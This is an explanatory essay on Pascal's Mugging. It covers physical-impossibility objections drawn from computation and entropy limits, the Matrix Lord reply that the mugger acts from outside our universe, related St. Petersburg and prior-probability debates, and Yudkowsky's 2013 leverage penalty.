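# The physical-impossibility objection to Pascal's Mugging and the Matrix Lord reply

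## The 2007 mugging and the objection from physics

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the results. It concerns threats and offers that are almost certainly empty, but whose stakes are so large that the usual expected-value calculation seems to require giving in to them. The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to believe in God. The mugging involves only finite stakes, so objections to the Wager that depend on the peculiarities of infinity do not apply to it.

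Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, posted the case on the blog Overcoming Bias in October 2007, under the title *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks you for five dollars. If you refuse, he says, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The Matrix is the simulated world in the 1999 film, which its inhabitants believe is real. The stranger claims that our world is a simulation too, and that he is in touch with whoever runs it. Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no principled reason for refusing.

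Yudkowsky's 2013 retelling, *Pascal's Muggle*, turns the threat into an offer to save lives and calls the stranger a Matrix Lord. Many people use the number 3^^^3 instead of the larger 3^^^^3, though the difference rarely matters to the argument.

### How a short description names a vast number

The pressure to pay comes from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The probabilities here are credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose the stranger threatens N people, and your credence that they will die is higher by p if you refuse than if you pay. Refusing then raises the expected number of deaths by p × N. If p is one in a trillion and the stranger threatens a trillion trillion people, refusing adds a trillion expected deaths, while paying costs five dollars.

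Yudkowsky argued that, on a standard way of setting probabilities, p does not shrink as fast as N grows, and he chose his number to show this. In Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation and equals 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. The number in the threat, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow and exceeds 3^^^3 by far more than 3^^^3 exceeds 3^^3.

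These numbers are enormous but easy to specify. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A typical hundred-digit number has a complexity of about 330 bits, because no program for it is much shorter than one that lists its digits. A program for 3^^^^3 needs only the rule for the arrows and a few small inputs. A prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before considering the evidence. The Solomonoff prior bases this probability on Kolmogorov complexity, halving it for every extra bit of program length and ignoring how much memory or time the program would use. Adding an arrow to the threat therefore halves the prior only a handful of times, but multiplies the stake by a factor too large to write out.

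Yudkowsky granted that the stranger's story is more complicated than it sounds, because a full description has to include the outer computer, its operator and the channel between the operator and the man in the street. If that description takes a million bits, the prior is about 10^-301,030. But a tower of only four threes is about 10^(3.6 trillion), and multiplying it by the prior barely changes the exponent.

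*A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed, roughly, that the number can be simple while a world in which that much is really at stake is not. The programmer Wei Dai replied in the comments by describing a program that models your brain and runs through possible scenarios until it finds one to which you assign a loss of 3^^^^3. The program's length is about the complexity of your brain plus the complexity of the number, so the prior is still far too large to cancel the stake. Dai later conceded that the construction fails if the values you assign are not computable, as they would not be if value itself tracked Kolmogorov complexity. Defining value that way, however, changes what the agent cares about and leaves the probabilities as they were.

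LessWrong's reference page on the puzzle reports a theorem by Peter de Blanc that extends the problem beyond any single mugger. If an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, and its finite values have no upper limit, then none of its options has a defined expected value. Yudkowsky posed the mugging as a problem for an AI that reasoned in roughly this way, because it would act on the calculation even when a person would dismiss the mugger.

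### What physics allows

One of the first commenters on the post, whom others in the thread call Andrew, denied its premises. He wrote that there are not 3^^^3 people, that "there is no machine that can simulate even one person", let alone so many, and that nobody has such powers. He also objected, on grounds unrelated to physics, that the stranger might just as well kill the people if you *did* pay. Yudkowsky replied that an agent who computes the two probabilities has no reason to find them exactly equal, and that any difference is enough. Even multiplying 3^^^^3 by 2 to the minus googolplex (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10^100) leaves it practically unchanged.

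Andrew gave no figures for the physical point, but physicists have calculated several that support it. Yudkowsky's post puts the number of atoms in the known universe at 10^80, far too few to make as many flesh-and-blood people as the stranger threatens to kill.

This stranger talks of simulating people, though, so the relevant limit is on computation. Seth Lloyd derived one from basic physics in *Computational capacity of the universe*. Quantum mechanics limits how many elementary steps a system can take per second, in proportion to its energy. From the energy of the matter within our horizon and the age of the universe, Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the big bang. A similar argument from entropy limits its memory to about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too. The larger figure is provisional because there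 is no complete quantum theory of gravity. Even if simulating and killing a person took only one operation, there could have been at most about 10^120 victims in the history of the universe.

Lloyd's count covers operations the universe has already performed, while the stranger is threatening a future act. A better guide to the future is the entropy of the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect us because space is expanding too fast. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, estimate this entropy at 2.6 × 10^122 in units of Boltzmann's constant, the natural unit of entropy. The entropy of everything inside the horizon totals only about 10^103. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) likewise treats the horizon figure as a possible upper bound on the entropy of the universe.

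The bound matters to the mugging because living raises the universe's entropy toward its limit. Egan and Lineweaver remark that life is possible only because the universe has not yet reached that limit, for which they cite a value near 10^123. If each life raised the total by a single unit, about 10^123 lives could take place before the end. A perfectly reversible computer might avoid this limit, so a far more generous estimate counts every distinguishable state as a separate person. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a system can be in, so an entropy of 2.6 × 10^122 corresponds to about 10^(10^122) states, and the same number of people.

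The stranger's number is still out of reach, and the towers show how early it gets away:

| Threes in the tower | Approximate value | What it exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27 | |
| 3 | 7.6 trillion | |
| 4 | 10^(3.6 × 10^12) | atoms (10^80), operations so far (10^120), the entropy bound (10^122) |
| 5 | 10^(10^(3.6 × 10^12)) | distinguishable states of our region, 10^(10^122) |

The last row follows from comparing the upper exponents, since 10 to the power of 3.6 trillion is vastly more than 10^122. *Biocosmology* (2022) extends the count of states from the event horizon to the whole observable universe, whose volume is about 25 times larger, and gets e^(10^124). A tower of five threes exceeds that number too. The tower for 3^^^3 has more than seven trillion further threes, so no plausible revision of the cosmology could make the stranger's threat possible. If our physics is all the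 physics there is, what he threatens cannot happen.

### The St. Petersburg precedent

Philosophers had discussed a similar argument long before, about the St. Petersburg game. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. You win 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and 2^n on toss n. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. If you maximized expected value, you would give everything you own to play, even though half of all games pay only 2 dollars.

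In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the offer because no bank is large enough to honour it, so whoever makes it is lying. Limiting the casino's funds greatly reduces the game's expected value. If the casino has 2^40 dollars, a little over a trillion, and pays out everything it has when a prize exceeds its funds, the game is worth 41 dollars. With a dollar for every atom in the known universe, it would be worth about 267.

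Yudkowsky made the same argument in the 2007 comments. Another commenter, Neel Krishnaswami, had argued from the St. Petersburg game that no outcome should have a value above some fixed limit. Yudkowsky replied that this was unnecessary because "the resources of the casino are finite" and one can put the limit into one's picture of the world instead. This reply was slightly awkward, since Andrew was also putting a limit into his picture of the world. Yudkowsky must have thought the cases differed because a casino is plainly inside our universe, while the stranger claims help from outside it.

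But being nearly sure that the casino's funds are limited is not enough to make the expected value finite. If you give a one-in-a-billion chance that it can pay any prize, however large, each possible toss still adds at least a billionth of a dollar to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible tosses, so the total is still infinite. To get a finite answer, you must either rule out unlimited funds completely or let your credence that the casino can cover a prize fall quickly enough as the prize grows.

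### Three versions of the objection

Versions of the physical-impossibility objection to the mugging differ in the credence they give the stranger's story. Version (a) gives it a credence of exactly zero. One commenter wrote in 2007 that, on straightforward physical assumptions, 3^^^^3 people would not fit into anyone's future light-cone (the part of space and time that a signal sent now could reach), "in which case the probability is literally zero". But the same commenter thought it unreasonable to assume that our apparent physics is the physics of the real world.

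If the zero is justified, the mugging fails, because zero times any number is zero. But a probability of zero can never be revised. A reasoner updates on evidence by multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so nothing the stranger did could bring someone who holds version (a) closer to believing him. The zero also protects only against numbers above the physical ceiling.

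Under version (b), the story is wildly improbable and gets a tiny credence that does not depend on the number claimed. This is probably what most people have in mind when they call the threat physically absurd. *Pascal's mugging* (Nick Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue that shares its title with the 2007 post, illustrates the problem with this version. Bostrom's mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a reward for his wallet. He says he has magic powers and can deliver any number of extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, and he values the wallet at one happy day. The mugger first mentions a reward of 10 quadrillion days, which would make the deal exactly fair, and then offers 1,000 quadrillion, for an expected gain of nearly 100 days. Pascal hands over the wallet. Because his credence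 is fixed, the mugger can always make the deal favorable by naming a large enough number. The final offer of 10^18 days is far below the limits in the table.

Pascal does better earlier in the dialogue. He allows one chance in 1,000 that the mugger will bring back 100 livres, but thinks 20,000 livres much less likely and doubts the man has that much money. This is Jeffrey's point about the bank, and it leads towards version (c), in which credence falls at least as fast as the number grows. If your credence in a threat against N people is at most c/N, the expected loss is at most c lives, whatever N the stranger picks. You can then keep your five dollars if c is small enough. The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a linear prior of this kind to bound what a mugger can extract.

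When pressed, Andrew argued for version (c). He wrote that anyone who can talk about 3^^^^3 can also talk about 1/3^^^^3. A commenter named Clough thought experience supported a steep decline, since a threat to kill 1,000 people worried him about a tenth as much as a threat to kill one, and a threat to kill a million did not worry him at all. Yudkowsky replied that a probability has to come from a calculation, and that the Solomonoff prior gives nothing so small. He added that an event is not less likely because it would be terrible. The first nuclear physicists had to work out whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and could not dismiss the possibility just because it would kill everybody.

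The physical limits put a ceiling on the number of victims, which would justify a credence that drops to zero once N passes it. They do not supply the missing calculation, because they give no reason for credence to fall steadily in proportion to N below the ceiling, or above it for someone who allows even a slight chance that the ceiling is not real. That decline needs a separate argument, such as the leverage penalty that the economist Robin Hanson suggested in the same thread.

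## The reply that the mugger acts from outside our universe

Every figure in the objection from physics describes our universe, but the mugger says his powers come from outside it. In the thread under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a commenter answered Andrew that if we live in a simulation, the world that runs it might have room for 3^^^^3 people. According to this reply, called the Matrix Lord reply, physicists' calculations hold for our universe but don't apply to the outer one, where the Matrix Lord lives and computes.

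Either our physics is all the physics there is, or it is not, so your credence in the threat is the sum of two terms:

P(threat is real) = P(only our physics) × 0 + P(other physics) × P(threat is real, given other physics)

Physics makes the first term zero, so your whole credence comes from the second term. You can't determine the size of that term by measuring our universe's energy or entropy.

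Confidence that our physics is the only physics lowers the probability of the mugger's threat, but not by enough to make the expected number of deaths negligible. Suppose you allow one chance in a trillion that some other physics exists. Your credence in the threat is then a trillionth of what it would be if you were certain of an outer universe, which takes twelve digits off the expected number of deaths. But 3^^^^3 has more digits than anyone could ever write down. Experiments can't make you confident enough to offset that, because they only test how things behave inside our universe, and a good enough simulation of our physics would give the same readings.

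The commenter who called the probability "literally zero", but doubted that the physics we observe is that of the real world, proposed a "Chalmers prior" as a stopgap. It is named after the philosopher David Chalmers, whom the commenter had once heard put the odds that we live in a matrix at about 10%. You decide in advance how much time to spend thinking about such scenarios, and stop when that time is up. This would let you walk away from the stranger, but it only limits your attention and doesn't reduce the second term.

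LessWrong users had much the same argument in 2011, about a made-up offer based on the St. Petersburg game. A self-proclaimed god would toss a coin and double the donor's reward with every tail. When a critic appealed to physics, the supposed god promised to stop time during the tosses. The critic answered that his values were not set up for a universe where one can ignore physics. The reply was that the laws of physics are "discovered, not known a-priori". That seems right, though incomplete. If we learned the laws from evidence, we must have begun by giving other laws some probability, and finite evidence almost never reduces that probability to exactly zero.

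### A million bits against a googolplex

The formula also shows what is wrong with version (b) of the objection, which gives the story a tiny credence that does not depend on the number of victims. Suppose again that the Matrix Lord story takes a million bits to describe, so that its Solomonoff prior is about 10^-301,030. Those bits describe both the outer universe and the stranger's connection to it, so this prior is the whole second term.

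| Lives threatened | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- |
| 10^80 | 10^-300,950 |
| 10^123 | 10^-300,907 |
| 10^301,030 | 1 |
| A googolplex, 10^(10^100) | 10^(10^100 − 301,030) |

A million-bit story is so improbable that you can safely ignore a threat to 10^80 people, or even to 10^123, roughly the number of lives that the entropy limit allows in our universe. But with a googolplex of victims, the prior hardly matters, since the exponent in the last row is still a hundred-digit number that begins with 94 nines. So the story's improbability doesn't cancel threats larger than the entropy limit allows, which are the ones that the appeal to physics was supposed to exclude.

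A defender of version (b) could say that the story takes more than a million bits to describe. But the description would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits to bring the googolplex down to one expected death. Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the observable universe could store 10^90 bits.

The numbers are much smaller in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*. His mugger also claims to act from elsewhere, as an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension", but he offers Pascal only 10^18 happy days. That is about 2.7 × 10^15 years, or 200,000 times the present age of the universe. The limits on computation do not obviously rule this out. Even if simulating one second of Pascal's life took 10^36 operations, the whole reward would take about 10^59, and Lloyd's limit is 10^120. The first term of the formula is then no longer zero, and the mugger has little need to claim that he acts from outside our universe. Pascal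 says he has come to distrust infinity, but he cannot object on that ground either, because the mugger says his powers are "strictly finite".

### Giving unlimited power zero credence

Version (a) requires the total to be exactly zero, so the second term must also be zero. You would have to be certain either that there is no other physics or that nobody with access to it would carry out the threat.

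One participant in the 2011 discussion argued for assigning zero credence to the claim that someone has unlimited power. The participant gave a credence of 4^-N to the claim that someone can grant at least 2^N units of value. A promise of 1,024 units then has a credence of about one in a million and an expected value of about a thousandth of a unit, and bigger promises have even lower expected values. Someone with unlimited power could keep every one of these promises, so the credence in unlimited power cannot be higher than 4^-N for any N and must therefore be zero.

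Others replied with Cromwell's rule, the statisticians' warning that if you start with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. They asked what would happen if physicists found a well-supported theory of everything which implied that such a being exists. The defender was willing to disbelieve it even then, and pointed out that probability theory already assigns zero to many events, such as a dart thrown at a line hitting any particular point.

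Another participant argued that evidence can raise even a credence of zero. Suppose someone tosses infinitely many coins. The probability that they all land heads is zero, but if you see every toss except the first ten and all of them are heads, your credence should rise to 1/1,024. This is correct, but the update requires infinitely many observations. A critic said that being unable to update in finite time is about as bad as being unable to update at all.

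It was also unclear which claims should get a probability of zero. The defender had no formal rule, only the intuition that gigantic promises are less credible because of their size. The person who wrote the original offer thought the Solomonoff prior supported the opposite conclusion, because a program for a god without limits may well be shorter than one for a god with some particular enormous limit.

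Even if infinite payoffs deserve zero credence, that zero does not apply to the stranger in the street, because 3^^^^3 is finite. This scheme stops him with the rule that credence falls as 4^-N while the promise grows as 2^N. Credence therefore varies inversely with the square of the stake, a steep form of version (c), where credence falls at least as fast as the number grows. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a similar package, with priors that shrink as the claimed effect grows and a zero for infinite effects. Both responses to finite threats depend on this decline in credence, which needs its own justification.

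A cruder way to reach a probability of zero is to round very small probabilities down. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a friend who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die with him. He wins a penny on 1 to 19 and owes you a "bazillion dollars" on 20. He treats losing as impossible, so he keeps playing until you own everything he has. The same bet works against any lower threshold if the die has enough sides.

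### Simulators with our physics

If a probability of zero is too strong, one can try to extend the objection to the outer universe by arguing that it has limits too. The simplest way is to assume that it has the same physics as ours. A commenter suggested something like this in 2007 as a way to estimate how often civilizations build simulated worlds, but warned that the estimate would be only as good as its assumptions.

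In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) calculated how much energy such simulators would need. Simulating the visible universe in full detail would take more energy than it contains. Starting a simulation of the Earth alone would take as much energy as a typical globular cluster would release if all its stars were converted into energy, and each further time step would take about as much again.

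Vazza also considered a coarser simulation of Earth, with only enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos passing through the planet. In two minutes, the Sun gives off enough energy to start that simulation. But even a computer made from a black hole, the fastest that known physics allows, would need geological ages to simulate a single second.

In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on this paper, Edge and Brown (2026) object that simulators could leave out almost everything nobody is looking at, as Bostrom proposed in 2003. Vazza expects the resources needed to grow quickly once many people share one world and do experiments in it, but Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it.

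This dispute is a side issue for the mugging. Simulators who share our physics and live in a universe like ours could not simulate 3^^^^3 people even if they could simulate us, so the objection from physics applies to them. The Matrix Lord claims to have different physics, and Vazza does not rule that out. He let six physical constants vary over 20 orders of magnitude while keeping the laws the same, and found combinations that would make the coarse Earth feasible. He placed universes with entirely different laws "beyond the bounds of falsifiability". He compared us to conscious creatures in Pac-Man, who would measure energy in Power Pellets and never guess that gravity exists.

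His result may help the stranger a little, because if a universe like ours cannot simulate us, anyone simulating us probably has much greater resources than such a universe provides. *We are probably not Sims* likewise infers that a simulating universe must differ greatly from the simulated one in size and information content, though its author doubts that we are simulated.

### A prior on the size of the outer universe

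If we don't know the outer universe's physics, we don't know its size either. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that an agent has no grounds to suppose a "real" universe is any particular size larger than ours, and so should not look for ways to exploit it. But an agent deciding whether to hand over the five dollars needs some credence about that size, even if it has little to base it on.

*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* proposes that the probability of a world of size n simulating our universe falls as 1/n^2. One factor of 1/n comes from a standard way to weight possible sizes when you know nothing about the scale of a quantity. The other comes from the fact that our universe has one particular size. A world of size n could simulate universes of roughly n different sizes, so the chance that it would simulate one of our size is about 1/n. According to the paper, either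 factor alone would be enough to defeat the mugging.

The 1/n weighting is not enough by itself. It gives every doubling of size the same weight, so sizes between 1,000 and 2,000 get as much as sizes between a million and two million. The stranger only needs a world at least as large as the number he names, and there are infinitely many doublings above any such number, so this prior favors his claim. With 1/n^2, the weights of all sizes from n upward add up to about 1/n, so credence falls in proportion to the claim, as version (c) requires. But this depends on the second factor, which assumes that the simulators choose a single universe to run. A larger world could run more universes, so the chance that ours is among them need not fall.

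The author also tried to derive the decline from complexity, arguing that a program that models a world of size n has to keep track of all n parts, so the world's complexity is about n even when the number n is easy to describe. Critics replied that this confuses the length of a program with the memory it uses. A short program can print the first 3^^^^3 digits of pi, and as far as anyone can tell those digits have no simple pattern.

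The author answered that a world also needs initial conditions, which count towards the length of its program, and that a short program could not produce 3^^^^3 *different* people. But a short program can run through every possible set of initial conditions up to some length and simulate them all. The author objected that picking out one of the results would take a long description. It would, but the stranger is threatening all of the people, so he doesn't need to pick one out.

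One could instead change the prior to penalize hypotheses for the memory they use. Yudkowsky considered this in 2007 and called it a "hack". The change would stop the mugging, but it would also favor the hypothesis that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory than real galaxies.

Nick Tarleton, another commenter on the 2007 post, passed on Michael Vassar's suggestion to count any number of identical lives as one. This does set a limit in every universe, because there are far fewer than 3^^^^3 different ways to be a human being. But it changes what you value but not the probabilities, and Tarleton noted that the mugger can get around it by threatening 3^^^^3 units of whatever you think is bad.

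Even a sound argument for 1/n^2 would leave some doubt about whether it was sound. Suppose you give one chance in a billion that the Solomonoff prior is the right one. Your credence in the million-bit story is then at least 10^-301,039, which the googolplex still far outweighs. The proponent of 1/n^2 objected that one could use this reply against anything. By the same reasoning, you should pay a passer-by who says "arglebargle 3^^^^3 banana", because you might have misheard a threat. The critic accepted this, saying that if value has no upper limit, expected values go wrong everywhere, with or without a mugger.

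The author nearly agreed for the case where the outer universe has unlimited resources. A short program there could torture n people, however large n is, so the 1/n argument fails. But the author argued that paying still cannot be the best choice, because you could create 3^^^^^3 people in paradise by outwitting the mugger and taking over his computer, and that number is large enough to outweigh how unlikely you are to succeed. A critic pointed out that dropping everything to pursue even smaller chances of even larger prizes is harder to accept than handing over five dollars. The author did not recommend doing so either, and meant only that the possibility of unlimited resources causes the problem before any mugger appears, which is a fair point but doesn't tell you how to decide.

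### Whether the possibilities cancel

Some people accept that the outer universe may be enormous but argue that this makes no difference to what you should do, because for every Matrix Lord who will kill if you refuse, there might be another who will kill if you pay. A commenter named Tom wrote in 2007 that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause endless deaths in the "real world", and that nobody worries about it because it might just as well prevent them.

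Yudkowsky agreed that this kind of reasoning works against the original Wager. For every god who rewards belief there could be a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, and it is easy to argue that infinite rewards cancel because they are all the same size. But finite stakes cancel only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, and he had already told Andrew not to expect that. Suppose the million-bit threat is one part in a billion more likely to come true if you refuse than if you pay. The difference in probability is about 10^-301,039, which again gives an enormous expected loss from refusing when the stranger threatens a googolplex of lives.

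Unlike the keyboard, the stranger has also made a threat. Commenters pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so his threat is at least weak evidence about what he will do. One skeptic answered that the stranger claims not to be an ordinary person, so what we know about people may not apply to him. If he is an ordinary person, he has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie. Both points weaken the evidence, but neither reduces it to zero. The person who made the 1/n^2 proposal was inclined to trust such a mugger no more than to distrust him, but admitted that it should not be hard to change the story so that the balance tips.

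The problem also remains if the difference favors refusing. When Andrew said that Yudkowsky was assuming the difference must favor paying, Yudkowsky told him to suppose it was negative. An agent that found refusing very slightly safer would keep its five dollars, but it would also sacrifice everything else it cared about to avoid paying.

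## The 2013 mugger who opens the sky, and the leverage penalty

Version (c) of the objection needs a reason for credence to fall in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Robin Hanson offered one in 2007, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. He thought it more promising to assume that harms to vast numbers of people have a "low correlation with what any random person claims" to be able to cause than to argue, as others had, that worlds containing such harms are improbable in themselves. Michael Vassar remarked that this was easy to prove. Yudkowsky had first taken Hanson's assumption for an arbitrary discount on large harms, but then he saw how the proof would go. If 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives.

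### Counting the people who could hold the button

Yudkowsky worked the idea out in *Pascal's Muggle*, posted in May 2013, and called it a leverage penalty. The penalty reduces a hypothesis's prior in proportion to the number of other people you alone could affect if the hypothesis were true.

The argument works by counting. People count as "solely responsible" for an event if the chain of causes behind it runs through at most ten people's decisions, so each event has at most ten such people. A decision counts as settling someone's fate only if at most ten decisions of similar weight affect that person. Each person's fate therefore involves at most 10 × 10 = 100 instances of sole responsibility, and a world of N people contains at most 100N. Anyone responsible for the fates of X people accounts for X of these instances, so there are at most 100N/X such people, and the chance that a randomly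 chosen person is one of them is at most 100/X. Yudkowsky usually drops the 100 and writes 1/X.

N cancels out, so the result holds in any finite world, whatever its size or laws. A physical limit, such as Lloyd's figure of 10^120 operations, implies that the people the stranger talks about cannot exist. The leverage penalty allows any number of them to exist, and makes it improbable only that you are the one who decides what happens to them. The Matrix Lord reply moves the story to a universe with more room, but that doesn't help the stranger here, because a larger universe also contains more people who are not in your position.

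One reader asked whether passers-by who overheard the stranger could believe him, since they have no leverage of their own. Another replied that the argument works without mentioning the listener, because the stranger is also one person among 3^^^3. The same reasoning applies to the passers-by, since hardly anyone in such a world lives on the street where its fate is decided.

The penalty also has to cover victims who are not people. Vassar pointed out in 2007 that the man with the button could threaten to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. If you could never have been a pig, the number of pigs does not make your position more surprising. Yudkowsky's 2013 version deals with this by counting causal nodes, the points in the web of cause and effect, instead of agents. A randomly chosen node has at most about a 100/3^^^3 chance of being in a unique position to affect 3^^^3 others. He claimed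 this only for finite webs, and suspected that if problems arise only in infinite ones, infinity itself may be the problem.

A reader suggested that the decline might follow without a leverage penalty, because probabilities have to add up to 1. The sum of 1/N over all whole numbers is infinite, so the probability that exactly N people exist cannot stay above 1/N for every large N. That is true, but it only constrains the probabilities as a group. As another reader replied, the Solomonoff prior assigns 3^^^3 a far higher probability than most numbers of similar size because 3^^^3 has such a short description, and the stranger can choose which number to name.

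### A hole in the sky

In the Harry Potter books, a Muggle is a person without magic. Yudkowsky uses the word for someone who assigns such a low prior probability to having a vast impact that no evidence could overcome it. He wrote two scenes to show what such a person would be like.

In the alley scene, a poorly dressed stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The listener puts the chance of being able to do so much good at about one in a googolplex, and declines. The stranger's clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies moving in them. A gap edged with blue fire opens overhead and shows the stranger seated at a keyboard. People on the nearby street scream, so they evidently see it too. The listener still declines. The stranger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for observatories to confirm it, or to let the listener experiment with the program that contains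 the googolplex people, but neither would change the listener's answer.

The listener's arithmetic is sound. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. Any exact sequence of a hundred coin tosses has a prior of 2^-100, and watching the tosses easily supplies the hundred bits needed to believe in it. A prior of one in a googolplex needs about 3.3 × 10^100 bits. No experience can provide that many, because the chance that your neurons rearranged themselves at random and faked the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. The listener admits that such a prior, though not zero, works in much the same way as zero.

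By now the listener accepts that the stranger is a Matrix Lord, so the Matrix Lord reply has succeeded completely, but the listener still refuses. Refusing looked sensible on an ordinary street and looks dogmatic now that the sky is burning, even though the listener is applying exactly the same rule.

### Equations that must be false

The other scene takes place a few days later, at the physics institute where the listener works. A colleague bursts in with simple equations that explain dark energy, whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. They fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. The listener works out that, if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex people. But we could prevent those people from existing by destroying ourselves first. This means we could affect a googolplex lives, so the listener concludes that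 the equations must be wrong.

The colleague wonders whether the effects of her actions might cancel out exactly. The listener thinks they won't, because perhaps a hundred billion people will have lived by the time humanity's future is decided, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion lowers its exponent, 10^100, by only 13.

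This scene does more damage to the objection from physics than the alley scene does, and it needs no mugger, magic or outer universe. The ceilings on the number of lives are inferred from measurements. The entropy bound of about 10^122, for example, applies to a horizon that exists because the universe's expansion is speeding up, so a new theory of dark energy could change it. People who gave zero credence to any number of lives above the present ceiling would have to reject the data showing that the ceiling was too low. They could avoid this by treating the ceiling as provisional, but then they would have to give larger numbers some credence above zero, and the mugger can multiply that credence by any number he likes.

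Physicists already accept a number far larger than a googolplex, the 10^(10^122) distinguishable states of our region. A googolplex does, however, far exceed the number of lives that the entropy bound allows if each one uses up at least a unit of entropy.

Yudkowsky had touched on this in 2007, when he wrote that nothing in physics prevents small events from having large effects. His example was the first replicator in the ancient seas, from which all later life descends.

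### Why you can believe that you live on Earth

If the leverage penalty made it impossible to believe in any large influence, it would refute itself, because human beings already seem to have a great deal. Yudkowsky applied it to our own situation. The galaxies we could one day reach contain around 10^80 atoms, and he used 10^80 centuries of life as a deliberately rough figure for the future they might support. About 10^11 humans have lived, for no more than a century or so each. If humanity as a whole is responsible for that future, the count allows 10^11 responsible people for each outcome where it previously allowed ten. The prior probability of being one of them is then about

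10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^-68

Overcoming this takes about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky estimated that the eyes take in about a megabit of data per second. Most of that data is not evidence for anything so unusual. The strength of the evidence depends on how rare your experiences are. If only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies, then looking around your room gives a likelihood ratio of about 10^69 in favor of your being an early human on Earth, slightly more than the prior requires.

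Once you accept that, more specific claims about your importance add little further improbability. Suppose 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that ends up saving the galaxies. A human being has a one in ten million chance of being one of them, which adds only seven powers of ten to the 68 already overcome.

All this assumes that your experience is what it appears to be. If simulators have made 10^20 copies of your present experience for every real one, your probable influence is much smaller. Yudkowsky thinks the leverage penalty doesn't force you to believe such copies exist when the stakes are only 10^80. It requires a consistent picture of the world, in which your experiences are at least as rare as the influence you think you have.

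Nobody's experiences are rare enough to support a claim about 3^^^3 people. In a world that large, enormous numbers of people would hallucinate the alley, the stranger and the fire by chance. Yudkowsky expected that even Boltzmann brains, minds that form briefly from random fluctuations, would far outnumber the people who are really in such a position.

He also estimated the strongest evidence that anyone could receive in a lifetime, a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26) "at the absurdly most". He assumed a megabit of sensory data per second for a century, with at least a one in a trillion chance of error in each bit. These assumptions actually give a much smaller number. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the senses deliver about 3.2 × 10^15 bits. If a bit is wrong at least once in 10^12 times, it can favor a hypothesis by at most about 10^12 to one. Multiplying the ratios for all the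 bits gives

(10^12)^(3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(4 × 10^16)

The correction strengthens his point, since a googolplex would need a ratio of 10^(10^100). A tower of four threes, about 10^(3.6 × 10^12), is below the ceiling, so a lifetime of flawless evidence could in principle convince you that this many lives depended on you. A tower of five threes, let alone 3^^^3, is far above the ceiling.

One reader objected that bits of data are not bits of evidence. Under probability theory, you can assign a probability of 1/3^^^3 to the next bit being a zero, and if a zero arrives, that bit could justify believing almost anything. Another reader replied that it would be crazy to be so certain about what you were going to see, given how easily people hallucinate. The reply seems right, and it means the ceiling depends mainly on how reliable the senses are. A faster stream of data raises the ceiling only if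 errors in different bits are independent, but a hallucination can corrupt all the bits at once.

### Paying a man you don't believe

Yudkowsky realized only later that someone with a leverage penalty would not necessarily behave like the Muggle in the alley. He retold the scene with 3^^^3 lives at stake. After the sky opens, the listener says the stranger is almost certainly lying, with a chance of honesty so small that "God couldn't find it with an electron microscope", but hands over the five dollars anyway.

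That morning, the listener would have given less than one chance in a billion to seeing such a thing. Taking this as a likelihood ratio of a billion to one, the credence rises from 1/3^^^3 to about 10^9/3^^^3. Multiplied by 3^^^3 lives, that is a billion lives for five dollars. The number of lives cancels for any X much greater than a billion:

(1/X) × 10^9 × X = 10^9

The answer would have been the same if the stranger had offered to save 3^^^4 people. He can raise the value of his offer only by producing better evidence, not by naming a larger number. The trick that worked on Bostrom's Pascal therefore fails, because it relied on Pascal keeping his credence fixed while the mugger increased the reward.

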